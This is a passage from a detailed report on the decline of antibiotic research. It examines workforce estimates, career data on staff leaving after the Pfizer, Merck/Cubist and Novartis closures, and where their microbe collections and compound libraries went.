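Broader searches show growth. *Antimicrobial Resistance*, a 2026 review of publication trends, found 308,290 papers on the subject in MEDLINE, the core of PubMed, nearly half of them from 2016 to 2025. The fitted growth rate since 1945 is 8.4% a year, which would double the yearly number of papers about every eight years. If growth had been steady at that rate, about 57% of all the papers would have come from those ten years, so growth has probably slowed, though it has not turned into decline.

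This is consistent with the Alliance's trial counts, because the search covers all research on resistance, including surveys of which bacteria are spreading in which hospitals. A field can gain thousands of epidemiologists while it loses medicinal chemists. But it does contradict a common version of the Alliance's finding, that the number of AMR researchers in general has halved.

The trials Dagli and colleagues counted are closer to what the Alliance counted, but they peaked in 2014, nearly 20 years after the Alliance's peak in 1995, and declined steadily after 2018. Dagli and colleagues selected trials that dealt with resistance, whereas the Alliance selected trials that named an antibiotic. Both found fewer trials in recent years, but the 1995 peak may reflect the many antibiotics that companies were launching then more than the size of the research workforce.

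An older estimate is far lower. *Breaking through the Wall* (Stern, Chorzelski and colleagues, 2017), a Boston Consulting Group report for the German health ministry, gave about 500 specialists at about 50 institutions, excluding doctoral students. The Alliance lists this figure in its table but leaves it out of the average. The report listed academic institutes and said that its list was incomplete. *The global preclinical antibacterial pipeline* (Theuretzbacher, Outterson and colleagues) found 407 antibacterial projects at 314 institutions in May 2019, which shows how much a list of 50 can miss. If each of the 314 institutions had ten specialists, the ratio in the 2017 report, they would employ about 3,100 people. That is close to the Alliance's estimate, but it is weak support because nobody counted how many people worked at each place.

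Early-stage work has been fairly stable since 2019. *Multi-year analysis of the global preclinical antibacterial pipeline* found between 121 and 145 research groups, including companies, universities and non-profits, in each of its four counts. The latest count found 244 drug candidates at 141 groups. The series starts after most of the large companies had left, so it can't show the effect of their departure, but it shows no sign of a continuing collapse.

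Staff can leave even when the number of groups holds steady, and many of the small firms are close to failing. In a 2023 survey by the BEAM Alliance, an association of small antibiotic companies, 54% of members did not have enough money to operate for another year, and 33% had less than €200,000 in cash.

### Where the staff of failed and closed programmes went

Career histories come closer to measuring lost know-how because they follow people who had it. The AMR Industry Alliance looked up the public LinkedIn profiles of 152 people who had worked at six companies. In their next job, 38 of them worked on antimicrobials, 93 did other research and 16 had left research. The Alliance could not tell what the other five did. After a second job change, 12 worked on antimicrobials, 42 did other research and 5 were outside research.

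The second set of figures adds up to 59, so only 59 people appear to have changed jobs twice, and the 12 in antimicrobials are 20% of them. Rex divided 12 by the original 152 and got 8%. Neither result matches the report's 10%.

It is also unclear how many of the 152 were still in the field at the time of the study, because the published figures don't include how many of the 38 later moved again. If all 38 did, only the 12 remained (8%). If none did, and the 12 had returned from other work, 50 remained (33%). If the 38 changed jobs as often as everyone else, about 35 remained (23%).

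According to the report's appendix, the six employers were small antimicrobial developers in financial trouble. The main text describes them only as companies that had funded AMR research and then abandoned it, which could also describe Pfizer or Novartis. Their staff lost their jobs in a different way from staff at a large company, which can move people to another department. Leeds, for example, transferred to business development within Novartis. The count also included people who might not have been researchers, so some of those counted as leaving may have had little antibiotic expertise.

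A better count comes from CARB-X, a funder of early antibiotic development run by Kevin Outterson. It identified 314 people at Novartis and eight smaller companies who had a master's degree, medical degree or doctorate and spent at least half their time on antibiotic research in June 2018. Five years later, 82% of them had left antibiotic research. That figure includes six people whom CARB-X could not find and assumed had left, but excluding them hardly changes it.

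The CARB-X count has a clear starting group and a fixed interval, and it defines who counts as a researcher. But Outterson described the result too broadly in the AMR Industry Alliance's article, as 82% of the people who had worked in antibacterial research. Several of the nine companies failed or left the field in those five years, so their staff were more likely to leave than researchers elsewhere.

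Smaller counts come from people who worked at the companies. Leeds (2025) wrote in *When passion is not enough* that of roughly 100 colleagues in antibacterial research at Novartis, only three still worked in it full time, all at one organisation. Skinner reported two recollections, one from a colleague at an unnamed large company and one from Ryan Cirz, a co-founder of Achaogen.

| Starting group | Still in the field | Share |
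|---|---|---|
| 152 people at six small companies | 38 in their next job | 25% |
| 314 people at nine companies, 2018 | About 57 in 2023 | 18% |
| 40 researchers at an unnamed large company | 5 | 13% |
| About 60 specialists at Achaogen | 6 | 10% |
| Roughly 100 people at Novartis | 3, full time | 3% |

These counts are not independent, because Achaogen and Novartis are both among CARB-X's nine companies. The unnamed company could also be Novartis, since Leeds says 40 antibacterial discovery scientists lost their jobs there. Still, in every count at least three-quarters of the staff left, and the CARB-X figure is the most reliable. With 18% instead of the 25% assumed in the earlier example of five specialisms, the chance that a field of four teams keeps every skill falls from 15% to about 5%.

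It is harder to say how many would have left anyway. *Talent at Risk* (Carr and Mamertino, 2026) found that 85% of scientists who enter discovery jobs in HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, polio and malnutrition leave those jobs within five years. That is slightly more than the 82% CARB-X found for antibiotics, even though the figure includes HIV, which the Alliance treats as a healthier field. But Carr and Mamertino followed new entrants, many of whom were probably in short-term posts, while CARB-X followed everyone employed on a certain date, including people with decades of experience. Losing an experienced project leader probably does far more damage than losing a trainee. Without career data for similar staff at failed cancer companies, no one can tell how much of the 82% is specific to antibiotics.

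### What a sound count would need

A reliable study of careers would begin with staff lists from before each closure, to include people without LinkedIn profiles. It would record each person's specialism and experience, check where they worked after fixed periods such as two, five and ten years, and do the same for staff at companies that closed programmes in other diseases. It would also record who moved together, since a headcount can't show whether a team survived, and count people entering the field. Enough newcomers could keep the workforce the same size despite an 82% loss of existing staff, but they would have fewer people to learn from. Leeds says young researchers already repeat work that failed 25 years ago, because nobody is there to tell them why it failed.

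Comparing two lists of names gives a better estimate of the total number of researchers than averaging several rough guesses. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If one list has n₁ people, another has n₂, and m people are on both, the total is about n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. Suppose a list of authors had 2,000 people, a list of inventors had 500, and 250 people were on both. Half the inventors would then be on the list of authors, which suggests that it contains about half of all researchers, so the total would be about 4,000.

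This only works if being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. Doctors who run trials seldom file patents and discovery chemists seldom run trials, so counting them together would make the overlap too small and the total too large. Estimating each specialism separately, using laboratory papers for the chemists and trial papers for the doctors, would avoid much of this error. It would also show which skills have become scarce, unlike a single total of 3,000.

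## Case histories of closed antibiotic units

Accounts of individual closures sometimes show whether anyone tried to keep a team together and why the attempt failed, which can't be learned from counts of how many people left the field. Pfizer, Merck and Novartis each closed a well-known antibacterial unit between 2011 and 2018. Journalists covered all three closures, but the job losses they reported are not directly comparable. Only the figure for Cubist, which Merck had bought, approximates the number of antibiotic researchers who lost their jobs.

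| Closure | Announced | Jobs cut | Whom the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, Groton, Connecticut | February 2011 | About 1,100 | Everyone Pfizer laid off in the area, across several fields of research |
| Merck, Cubist's laboratories in Lexington, Massachusetts | 5 March 2015 | About 120 | Discovery and other non-clinical staff at an antibiotic company |
| Novartis, Emeryville, California | July 2018 | About 140 | Antibacterial and antiviral researchers, plus supporting departments |

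### Pfizer at Groton, 2011

Pfizer planned to make its Groton cuts over 18 months and lay off about a quarter of its local workforce, according to *Pfizer laying off 1,100 locally as it cuts R&D expenses* in The Day, the local newspaper. The cuts went far beyond antibiotics. Cressey (2011) reported in *Pfizer slashes RD* that the company was also closing its laboratories at Sandwich in England, where 2,400 people worked, and cutting at least $1 billion from its planned 2012 research budget. Its patent on the cholesterol drug Lipitor, then the world's best-selling medicine, would expire in November 2011.

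Pfizer's antibacterial staff had little warning. John Quinn, a specialist in Gram-negative infections, had joined the company in 2008. He recalled in FRONTLINE's American television documentary *Hunting the Nightmare Bacteria* that an email gave him two hours' notice of an emergency meeting. Brad Spellberg, an infectious-disease physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, sat on the board that advised Pfizer on which molecules to develop. He told Childress (2013), in *Dr. Brad Spellberg*, that when a friend mentioned a rumour of the closure, he said it was impossible because the board was due to meet in a couple of weeks.

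Officially, Pfizer was moving the unit to Shanghai. CenterWatch's *Pfizer to gradually move antibacterials operations to China* reported that some Groton scientists would stay for up to two years to see the later-stage drugs through, while newer projects would go to China as soon as the laboratory there opened. Spellberg thought it unrealistic to ask dozens of experts to move their families to China, so a new team would have had to take over the work. The move would have taken the compounds and reports to Shanghai but left most of the tacit knowledge in Connecticut. Josh Bloom of the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, similarly objected at the time that it takes skill just to get the bacteria to grow.

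On 12 November 2011 David Shlaes, a consultant who had once run infectious-disease research at the drug company Wyeth, wrote on his blog that Pfizer had told its staff the Shanghai plan was cancelled. Two days later a Pfizer spokeswoman replied, in The Day's *Pfizer delays plan for unit in China to do antibacterials research*, that the company had put the unit on a longer timeline to spend more on drugs already in mid-stage trials. Pfizer's departing head of research in Asia described the move as "pausing", according to The Pink Sheet's *Pfizer's Richard Connell On "Pausing" Anti-Infectives Research In China*. FRONTLINE reported in its 2017 update of the documentary that Pfizer was still not investing in antibiotic research, so the delay had the same effect as a cancellation.

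Spellberg tried to save part of the team by setting up a public-private partnership in laboratories at Yale Science Park, where he would hire Pfizer scientists to continue some of the company's antibiotic research. Nine months after the closure announcement, he told The Day that he could not get it started because most of the top antibacterial researchers had left before his proposal gained traction. Pfizer's plan at that point still had some scientists staying in Groton for more than another year. Apparently the best people did not wait, and nine months was too short for an outsider to organise a new employer for them. This is Spellberg's account alone, and the newspaper did not report whom he had approached, who would have paid or where the scientists had gone.

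In November 2011, Shlaes wrote in *The Perfect Storm Intensifies*, a post on the blog Antibiotics – The Perfect Storm, that Pfizer had asked him to suggest someone to lead the Shanghai unit. He answered that nobody who knew how the company had treated its scientists would trust it enough to take the job, and that it could have offered the post to the people it had just fired. He concluded that Pfizer was "lost" without this expertise.

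Pfizer disagreed. It told The Day that it had kept medicinal chemists, clinical pharmacologists and other specialists with antibacterial experience at Groton, and that its vaccine researchers also understood infections. Shlaes had claimed in one paragraph that Pfizer had lost all of its internal expertise and in another that it had lost "virtually all". But the specialists Pfizer named now belonged to a centre that provided services such as chemistry and drug-safety testing to the company's other research units, so a chemist could keep a job there and rarely work on antibiotics again. Pfizer did not mention microbiologists, whom Shlaes described as out of work in large numbers, and antibacterial chemists need someone to test their compounds.

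Shlaes contrasted this with Wyeth, which left the field but kept a small core of scientists to support its antibiotic tigecycline through development and marketing. These scientists could not discover a new drug, but they preserved the knowledge that tigecycline required.

Only part of what happened to Pfizer's own projects is public. In November 2011 the company said it had several Gram-negative projects close to human trials. *Dr. Charles Knirsch* (Childress, 2013), an interview with Pfizer's vice-president of clinical research, gives the fullest later account. Pfizer took sutezolid, a tuberculosis drug, as far as Phase II and licensed it in the summer of 2013 to Sequella, which Knirsch described as a better home because it concentrated on that disease. He named none of the Gram-negative compounds, but said that some had proved toxic in animals or people, others did not dissolve well enough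 to be injected into a vein, and some had not yet reached animal tests. Pfizer also had agreements that let the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, study compounds that Pfizer lacked the resources to pursue. When Childress asked Spellberg the same year where the compounds were, he did not know, but he thought it reasonable to assume that some were sitting on a shelf.

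The two men seem to disagree about how much Pfizer gave up. Spellberg called its antibacterial pipeline probably the most important in the world, while Knirsch said the Gram-negative work had met with limited success. Both could be right. Spellberg added that most of the molecules were at an early stage, and most drug candidates fail even after reaching human trials, so most of the molecules in even an excellent early pipeline would fail. Pfizer still gave up a better-than-usual chance of finding one that worked.

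Knirsch attributed the decision to difficult science, unclear approval rules and doubtful returns, and said that Pfizer moved the money to vaccines because it expected more success there. He was not worried about the team. He told Childress that new people bring new ideas, and that keeping a group on a problem it isn't solving does little for morale. The research on scientists who died in mid-career partly supports his view, but the newcomers in those fields had grants and jobs to move into. Knirsch expected plenty of people to return to antibacterial work once the science improved, though in the same interview he said the industry's best medicinal chemists were very few and compared them to Rembrandt.

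### Merck and Cubist, 2014–2015

Cubist Pharmaceuticals had spent more than 20 years on antibiotics, and its main product, Cubicin, earned roughly $1 billion a year. On 8 December 2014, Merck agreed to buy the company for $8.4 billion plus $1.1 billion of net debt. In the announcement of the deal (Merck, 2014), Merck's chief executive praised Cubist's expertise and proposed to combine it with Merck's global reach. Cubist's chief executive said he was confident that its mission would continue.

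Merck completed its purchase of Cubist on 22 January 2015, according to CHEManager's *Merck & Co to Cut Jobs at Newly Acquired Cubist*. Six weeks later, on 5 March, it told staff that it was closing Cubist's drug discovery department. Press reports gave the number of jobs cut as either 120 or 128. Merck's legal notice to Massachusetts listed 128 jobs, to end over two weeks from 5 May, but the company found other posts for a few people, which left about 120 layoffs, according to FierceBiotech's *Merck to shutter Cubist unit in May* (2015). That was around a fifth of Cubist's 600 employees in the state.

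According to the notice, the staff also had no "bumping rights", which had let senior workers at Lockheed take junior workers' jobs. An experienced Cubist chemist therefore could not use seniority to claim a job elsewhere in Merck.

Senior people had started leaving before the announcement. Cubist's chief scientific officer, Steven Gilman, left on the day Merck completed the purchase and called his departure amicable and expected. Recruiters told the Boston Business Journal that many other executives had been looking for new jobs for months (McDermid, 2015, *Cubist Employees Have Been Looking for New Jobs the Past Three Months*). Recruiters benefit from describing the people they place as highly sought after, and these were executives rather than laboratory staff. Still, a funder who waited for the layoff notice would have been too late for some of Cubist's leaders, just as Spellberg was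 too late for Pfizer's scientists.

Merck kept Cubist's products and said it would finish the clinical trials of Cubist's drugs and move some of the earlier projects to its other laboratories, but it declined to tell BioCentury which ones (*Merck disbands discovery team at Cubist subsidiary*, 2015). The chemists who received those projects would have had Cubist's compounds and reports without the people who had made them. Merck had its own antibiotic researchers and was already testing relebactam, a drug that protects other antibiotics from bacterial enzymes, so it was better placed to take over such projects than a newcomer.

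For several years after the Cubist closure, an outsider would have had trouble seeing any change in Merck's project list. According to the science journalist LeMieux, the head of the Access to Medicine Foundation still counted Merck in 2018 among the large companies with a dedicated commitment to antibiotic research. The foundation's percentages imply that Merck still had about 13 projects in 2021, before the number fell to two. Merck had other research sites and other reasons to cut, so the Cubist closure may explain little of that fall. But drugs take so long to develop that a company can close a discovery team and still look active for most of a decade.

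Small antibiotic firms usually hope for a sale like Cubist's to Merck. Cubist's shareholders received 35% more than the recent share price, and the sale preserved the marketed drugs but not the group most likely to find the next drug. At the same time, AstraZeneca was instead turning its own antibacterial unit in Massachusetts into a separate company.

### Novartis at Emeryville, 2018

Novartis announced in July 2018 that it would end antibacterial and antiviral research at Emeryville, near San Francisco. Vas Narasimhan, who had become chief executive in February, wanted to concentrate on areas such as gene therapy for cancer, neuroscience and eye disease, according to *Novartis Exits Antibiotics Research, Cuts 140 Jobs in Bay Area* (Kasumov, 2018). Two years earlier, the company had signed the drug industry's joint declaration on antimicrobial resistance, issued at Davos, and a later roadmap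 for carrying it out.

Accounts of this closure usually cite the loss of 140 jobs, which overstates the number of antibiotic researchers affected. The total included people working on hepatitis B and respiratory viruses. A company spokesman told Healio (*Novartis exit more bad news for antibiotics research*, 2018) that the decision would also affect pharmacology, protein science, computing and project management. Jennifer Leeds, Novartis's head of antibacterial discovery, counted only 40 scientists in her field who lost their jobs. The supporting departments matter too, since a discovery chemist needs pharmacologists, but many people in those departments could do the same work on another disease.

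Unlike Pfizer, Novartis did not blame the science. It called its antibacterial and antiviral programmes scientifically compelling, according to Scrip's *Alarm As Novartis Exits Antibiotics Space* (2018). In Modern Optometry's *Novartis Exits Antibacterial, Antiviral Research* (2018), a spokesman said that the medicines had a market but that Novartis was not the right company to develop them. If the programmes were as good as Novartis said, it was dispersing a team whose methods worked. However, Novartis was trying to license the programmes to other firms at the time, so it had good reason to praise them and say they had a market. Leeds was blunter about the market, telling LeMieux that the commercial model was "critically challenged" and that large companies might not be able to sustain the infrastructure it required.

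According to BioCentury's *Novartis drops antibiotic, antiviral research* (2018), the programmes on offer included preclinical projects and LYS228, an antibiotic then in two Phase II trials, one each for complicated abdominal and urinary infections. Gilead, which specialises in antiviral drugs, soon made a deal for some of the antiviral work, according to Scrip. The Access to Medicine Foundation had counted 32 antimicrobial projects at Novartis that year, but Novartis kept its Institute for Tropical Diseases in the Bay Area, so it may not have offered all of them. It also shared some of its data with other researchers. All these recipients got what Novartis could write down or ship.

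Leeds stayed at Novartis in business development and became head of "search and evaluation" for the western United States and Canada, finding outside science that the company might license or invest in, according to Harvard Medical School's *Jennifer Leeds*. Meade-Kelly (2020), in an article for Novartis titled *Building collaborations to fight a pandemic*, described her arranging partnerships against COVID-19 that year. Novartis had absorbed her into another part of the company, where her knowledge of infectious disease remained useful, but she no longer had a laboratory or a team to pass it on to.

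She has since retired. In a 2024 interview republished by the AMR Industry Alliance, she said that dismantling the team had been emotionally harder than building it.

### How far to trust the witnesses

Shlaes, Spellberg and Leeds supply much of what outsiders know about these closures, and all three have something at stake. Shlaes advises small anti-infective companies and the venture investors who fund them. He has argued for easier approval rules, according to The Day's *Book argues for more antibiotics research*, and for large government payments for new antibiotics (Shlaes, 2024, in *Antibiotics*). His clients would benefit from both. Spellberg wrote a popular book about resistance and favours public-private partnerships of the kind he tried to create at Yale. Leeds now works as a consultant and helps lead a task force that aims to bring applied microbiologists back into the field, according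 to the American Society for Microbiology's profile *Jennifer A. Leeds, Ph.D*.

Shlaes, Spellberg and Quinn are not independent of one another as sources on the Pfizer closure. Quinn was a friend of Shlaes, and the publisher's page for Shlaes's book *Antibiotics* quotes Spellberg. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

Few of the scientists who lost their jobs have spoken publicly. Schwartz and Young (2013) recall in *On John Quinn* that the documentary's producers approached many former Pfizer researchers, but only Quinn agreed to talk on camera. Some may have feared for their next job or had agreements with Pfizer. Those who moved happily to cancer research also have little reason to give interviews about antibiotics, so the published testimony probably comes disproportionately from people who regret the closures.

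In 2018 Leeds spoke as a Novartis executive, and one of her remarks to LeMieux repeats the company's press statement almost word for word. She suggested then that universities and small firms could carry the work forward. Six years later, in retirement, she stressed how few experienced people they could call on. The later account is probably closer to her own view, since she no longer spoke for Novartis. It is also consistent with the losses that CARB-X counted at Novartis and eight other companies.

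Spellberg told Childress that leaving antibiotics had probably been the right decision for Pfizer's shareholders. This admission deserves more weight because it weakens his own case. His estimate that the field would need "years to decades" to recover is harder to assess because he did not define recovery.

Shlaes's most important claim is that a company without its own antibiotic experts can't judge a drug it might license, which is the problem of absorptive capacity in practice. He made it about Pfizer in 2011, when clients told him that Pfizer's business staff wanted to discuss the clients' antibiotics, and repeated it about large companies in general in 2024. Pfizer's later behaviour is a partial test of the claim. In 2016, according to Kasumov, it bought AstraZeneca's small-molecule antibiotics business, including several drugs still in development, so it could still evaluate antibiotics,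 or at least thought it could. By then it also had drugs to look after, and it later introduced a vice-president for antibacterial and antifungal medical affairs on its podcast. But a drug with trial results is much easier to assess than a new lead from a university, so Shlaes's warning applies best to new leads.

Shlaes's own career suggests another limit to the claim, since a company can hire people like him. Investors already pay him to evaluate anti-infective firms, according to the author's note in his book, and in 2011 he joked that Pfizer's layoffs would bring him more competition in consulting. By Cohen and Levinthal's argument, the company would still need someone inside who can tell good advice from bad. One retained expert, such as Leeds at Novartis, might be enough until she retires. A proper test would compare how often licensed antibiotics succeed at companies with and without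 their own antibacterial units.

The prediction that Pfizer would fail to develop its remaining projects is even harder to use as evidence. Pfizer did give up sutezolid, and by 2013 Spellberg had seen no public sign of progress on the others. Shlaes would blame the loss of staff, while Knirsch blamed toxicity and poor solubility. We would expect failure under either explanation, so the failures aren't evidence for one over the other. Shlaes's claim that fired scientists would refuse to return also went untested, because Pfizer shelved the Shanghai unit and never made them an offer.

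Writing on Antibiotics – The Perfect Storm in 2016, Shlaes also warned that the NIH committees that decide which research to fund were losing their experienced members. Most committee members were academics, and he thought many of them were poorly prepared to judge a drug discovery project. A few industry researchers used to explain the weaknesses of each proposal, but they were retiring or moving to other fields. He gave no figures, but the claim is easy to check if the NIH keeps lists of its committee members and their employers.

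Henry Skinner of the AMR Action Fund worries that the loss of talent could also weaken regulators' ability to evaluate new antibiotics, as he wrote in the article that the AMR Industry Alliance republished. So far the opposite seems to have happened at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Shlaes, one of the agency's harshest critics, says its handling of antibiotic trials has improved considerably since about 2012, while large companies were leaving.

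Industry experts may have contributed to that improvement. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2011, Shlaes described a pneumonia trial that had screened 860 patients and enrolled only 32, as he reported on Antibiotics – The Perfect Storm. The trial turned away 220 people because they had already received an antibiotic, which doctors normally give at once to anyone seriously ill with pneumonia. About half the committee then supported allowing one earlier dose of a short-acting drug, although Shlaes credited another speaker with the most persuasive argument. Academics could have worked out that excluding these patients would slow recruitment, but they would not have known by how much without running such a trial.

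Shlaes's most informative testimony concerns a project that failed while he was in charge. In *Chasing Resistance* (2026), he recalls that around 2000 Wyeth wanted to improve on a GSK compound that blocked the enzymes bacteria use to destroy penicillins. GSK refused to sell the rights and doubted that Wyeth could improve on its chemistry. Wyeth's American chemists knew antibiotics well but had no experience with penems, the family of molecules involved. Ten chemists at its Japanese affiliate had that experience, but Wyeth was about to close the affiliate. Shlaes persuaded management to keep the chemists for one more year.

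Within that year the combined team had several compounds that worked in infected mice, and had made enough of the best two for formal safety tests. Shlaes says they could not have done it without the Japanese chemists. This is unusually direct evidence that antibacterial skill can be specific to a single chemical family, and that a company can keep a group with that skill for a limited time at a limited cost. Then the lead compound damaged the animals' kidneys and the backup was no better. Shlaes concluded that more chemistry was unlikely to help, and most of the ten lost their jobs after all.

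## What became of the microbe collections, compound libraries and data

When a company dismisses its antibiotic researchers, it still owns the microbes they collected and the results they wrote down. Pfizer and Merck, which had two of the largest natural-product collections, both gave theirs away. Most of the strains and extracts that outsiders can trace still exist, but they are dispersed. The data have fared worse, because companies published only a small part of what their scientists learned.

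### Pfizer's microbes in Florida

Pfizer had been building its collection since the early 20th century, partly by buying other companies. Wildman (2003), in *The fall and rise of natural products screening for drug discovery*, says that it had already ended its natural-product research by then, so some of the strains may have sat untouched for about 15 years. Pfizer eventually held a competition to find them a new home, according to Florida Physician's *A Living Library*. The winner was Ben Shen, a chemist at the Scripps Research Institute in Jupiter, Florida, and an expert on actinobacteria, the group that includes Waksman's soil actinomycetes. The microbes arrived in 2018, seven years after Pfizer announced the closure at Groton. (The University of Florida has run the Jupiter site since 2022.)

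Shen's collection held 217,352 strains, more than 210,000 of them from Pfizer, according to *Scripps Acquires Pfizer's Massive Microbial Library* (Akst). About half the collection, mostly freeze-dried in glass ampoules, filled a cold room the size of a shed, and more than 30 freezers held the rest. By comparison, the US Department of Agriculture's collection in Peoria, Illinois, one of the largest public collections in the world, has about 98,000 microbes, according to *Preserving US microbe collections sparks future discoveries* (Boundy-Mills, McCluskey and colleagues, 2020).

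The public catalogue covers only part of this material. In June 2026 the Natural Products Discovery Center's *Welcome to the NPDC Portal!* listed 122,552 strains, all under actinobacteria, which leaves out about 95,000 other bacteria and fungi. The centre, which Shen directs, had assembled 18,762 genomes, enough for 15% of the catalogue. It released the first 8,490 in December 2023 and has since added about 4,100 a year. At that rate, it would need another 25 years to finish. The pace could soon change, because *About NPDC* lists December 2026 as the end of the centre's sequencing project with the Joint Genome Institute, a US government laboratory.

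Some of the old labels may be wrong. *The Natural Products Discovery Center* (2024), a preprint by Kalkreuter, Kautsar and colleagues, reports that 7,142 of the first 8,490 sequenced strains were actinobacteria. The centre may have sequenced some other bacteria on purpose, but if it did not, about one strain in six is not what the catalogue's heading suggests.

Researchers anywhere in the world can request strains through the portal. UF Scripps says the sequenced strains are available immediately, and NCBI, the American agency that stores many of the genomes, says researchers can obtain all the others too. A sequenced strain is much easier to choose because its genome shows its biosynthetic gene clusters, which are sets of genes that together make a natural product.

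The centre estimates that its 125,000 strains could make 3.75 million natural products, assuming about 30 clusters per strain. Scientists already know about 20,000 from actinobacteria. The centre concedes that many strains make the same or similar chemicals, but considers this unlikely to reduce the total fundamentally. Its own genomes suggest a much larger reduction. Kalkreuter and colleagues found about 7,000 new families of gene clusters in the first 8,490 genomes, or less than one per strain. At that rate the whole catalogue would contain about 100,000 new families, and probably fewer because later strains will repeat families found in earlier ones. A family can include several related chemicals, but the number of families is a better guide to how much unfamiliar chemistry the collection holds.

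Similar arithmetic has misled drug companies before. Robert Borris, a natural-products chemist formerly at Merck, recalls conference speakers in the 1990s who took the number of drugs found in a few thousand plant species and scaled it up to all 300,000. He thinks this led countries to ask higher prices for access to their plants and raised the hopes of company managers, who gave up on natural products when the drugs did not appear (Borris 2017, in *Bioprospecting*).

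Discoveries from the Florida collection are still at an early stage. In 2025 the centre's scientists reported new antibiotics containing an unusual chlorinated building block, and in June 2026 they posted a preprint on compounds that kill malaria parasites in both the blood and liver stages. The centre's publication list also includes work on a chemical that acts against *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside parasitic worms, and several studies of how microbes make their products. None of the 21 research articles on the list describes a trial in people.

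Pfizer's strains were not the source of everything on that list either. Six of the articles date from 2014 to 2017, before the strains arrived, and the list does not separate Pfizer's microbes from the several thousand that Shen already had. The discovery that Florida Physician puts first, the tiancimycins, is a family of highly toxic chemicals that Shen's team attached to antibodies to attack tumours. They belong to a class called enediynes. *Strain Prioritization and Genome Mining for Enediyne Natural Products* (Yan, Ge and colleagues, 2016) described his laboratory's search for that class in December 2016, before Pfizer's strains arrived, so the tiancimycins probably came from his earlier strains.

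### Why nobody can collect the same strains again

Since 2014, many countries have passed laws under the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement that entitles a country to a share of the benefits when someone commercialises its organisms. A foreign collector needs a permit, the country's informed consent and agreed terms. Boundy-Mills and colleagues say it has become extremely difficult to build a geographically diverse collection. Pfizer's strains came from more than 75 countries, so anyone replacing them would have to negotiate dozens of agreements.

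Even with permission, researchers would find that many of the original sites are now farmland or towns. Florida Physician says that some of the organisms are probably extinct in the wild. That is plausible but nearly impossible to check, because nobody can search all the soil in a country for one bacterium.

A team could still build a new collection about the size of the Florida catalogue. *Discovering new bioactive molecules from microbial sources* describes a library owned by Naicons, an Italian antibiotic company. Scientists isolated about 60,000 new strains for the library between 1996 and 2005, and at that pace of 6,000 a year, matching the Florida catalogue would take about 20 years. They did this before the Nagoya Protocol, but a scientist who collects close to home avoids most of the negotiation with foreign governments that the protocol involves. *Lessons from assembling a microbial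 natural product and pre-fractionated extract library* describes how a university laboratory built a new library.

The value of the old strains for finding antibiotics therefore depends on whether they make chemicals that fresh soil bacteria don't. The 7,000 new families are encouraging, but a fair test would be to sequence as many newly collected local strains as old ones and count the new families in them.

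### Merck's divided collection

Merck closed its natural-product research in the United States and Spain in spring 2008, after more than 50 years, citing cost. Borris says most of the large American drug companies left the field in the same way and did not keep even a small core of experienced scientists who could restart the work. Merck's strains and extracts ended up with two organisations.

The Spanish part became Fundación MEDINA, a non-profit research centre in Granada that Merck set up with the University of Granada and the regional government of Andalusia. Genilloud (2012) reports in *Fundacion medina, a public-private model for microbial natural products drug discovery* that the centre took over Merck's Spanish research programmes and one of the world's largest screening libraries. By then its scientists were isolating new species that others had thought impossible to grow, and working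 out the structures of the chemicals they found. MEDINA is still active. In *AntibioticDB*, a 2026 paper about a database of antibacterial compounds, Galarion, Hennessy and colleagues thank Olga Genilloud, MEDINA's scientific director, for testing their website.

In June 2011 Merck announced that it would give its natural-products library and a grant of undisclosed size to the Institute for Hepatitis and Virus Research in Doylestown, Pennsylvania, which was the research arm of a hepatitis charity (Institute for Hepatitis and Virus Research, 2011). *Merck Donates Natural Product Library* (Connors, 2011) reported that the library had more than 100,000 extracts. Merck kept the right to apply to use it, according to the announcement on CSRwire, a corporate news service. That October the institute opened a Natural Products Discovery Institute to run the library, according to *Merck natural products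 library relaunched at Pennsylvania Biotech Center* (MedCity News, 2011).

An extract doesn't last as long as a strain because every test uses some of it up. Once it is gone, the owner has to grow the organism again, and it may not make the same chemicals. The Pennsylvania library was worth much more because it came with reserve material and many of the living cultures. In 2012 the institute and MEDINA began offering their combined collections of more than 200,000 samples for a fee or in joint projects. Dombrowski, Sigmund and colleagues (2012) explained in *The NPDI and Fundacion Medina collections combined again for natural products discovery* that Merck had originally built the two collections to complement each other.

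Outside researchers did use the Pennsylvania library. A funding record on Grantome shows that an American government cancer laboratory obtained 8,000 of its fungal extracts. Ondeyka, Sigmund and colleagues (2015), in *Natural products discovery, genome mining and the NPDI collection*, were still offering the library to all scientists. Wackett (2016), in *Genomics for natural product discovery*, reported that the institute had more than 30,000 fungi and actinomycetes. The institute's achievements since then are much less clear than MEDINA's.

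Connors, who had also worked at Merck, warned that small research groups can do excellent work with natural products but don't always have the biological targets that a large company has to screen them against. The Pennsylvania institute depended on others to bring it projects, while MEDINA had its own drug discovery programmes.

The staff who moved with the Spanish collection may be only part of the reason it did better. Their importance would fit Waldinger's finding that German universities suffered more from losing scientists than from losing buildings. But MEDINA also had the backing of a university and a regional government, and it took over a research programme, while the Pennsylvania library changed hands three years after Merck had stopped the work. The Pennsylvania institute also had expertise, since the joint offer in 2012 advertised decades of experience in the drug industry.

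The table adds Pfizer's collection and two smaller ones to the comparison. According to Boundy-Mills and colleagues, a company called Phytera began growing the plant cells in the 1990s to look for drugs against infections.

| Collection | Where it went | Who took it over |
|---|---|---|
| Merck, Spain | Fundación MEDINA, Granada | A new centre that continued Merck's programmes |
| Merck, more than 100,000 extracts | Natural Products Discovery Institute, Pennsylvania | A hepatitis research institute that opened a new unit for it |
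| Pfizer, more than 210,000 strains | Scripps, Florida | An established actinobacteria laboratory |
| Lepetit, about 8,000 strains | Naicons, Italy | An antibiotic company that also owns 60,000 newer strains |
| Phytera, cells from over 2,000 plant species | University of Massachusetts, after two other companies | A university that opened it to the public |

Pfizer's collection went to Shen's team, specialists who had not built it but have since sequenced thousands of strains and published new compounds. This suggests that a recipient with the skills to use the material doesn't need the original staff, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity would predict. Holding a competition helped Pfizer choose such a recipient. The team could not inherit what Pfizer's scientists remembered trying with each strain, except where the scientists had written it down.

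### Collections that disappeared

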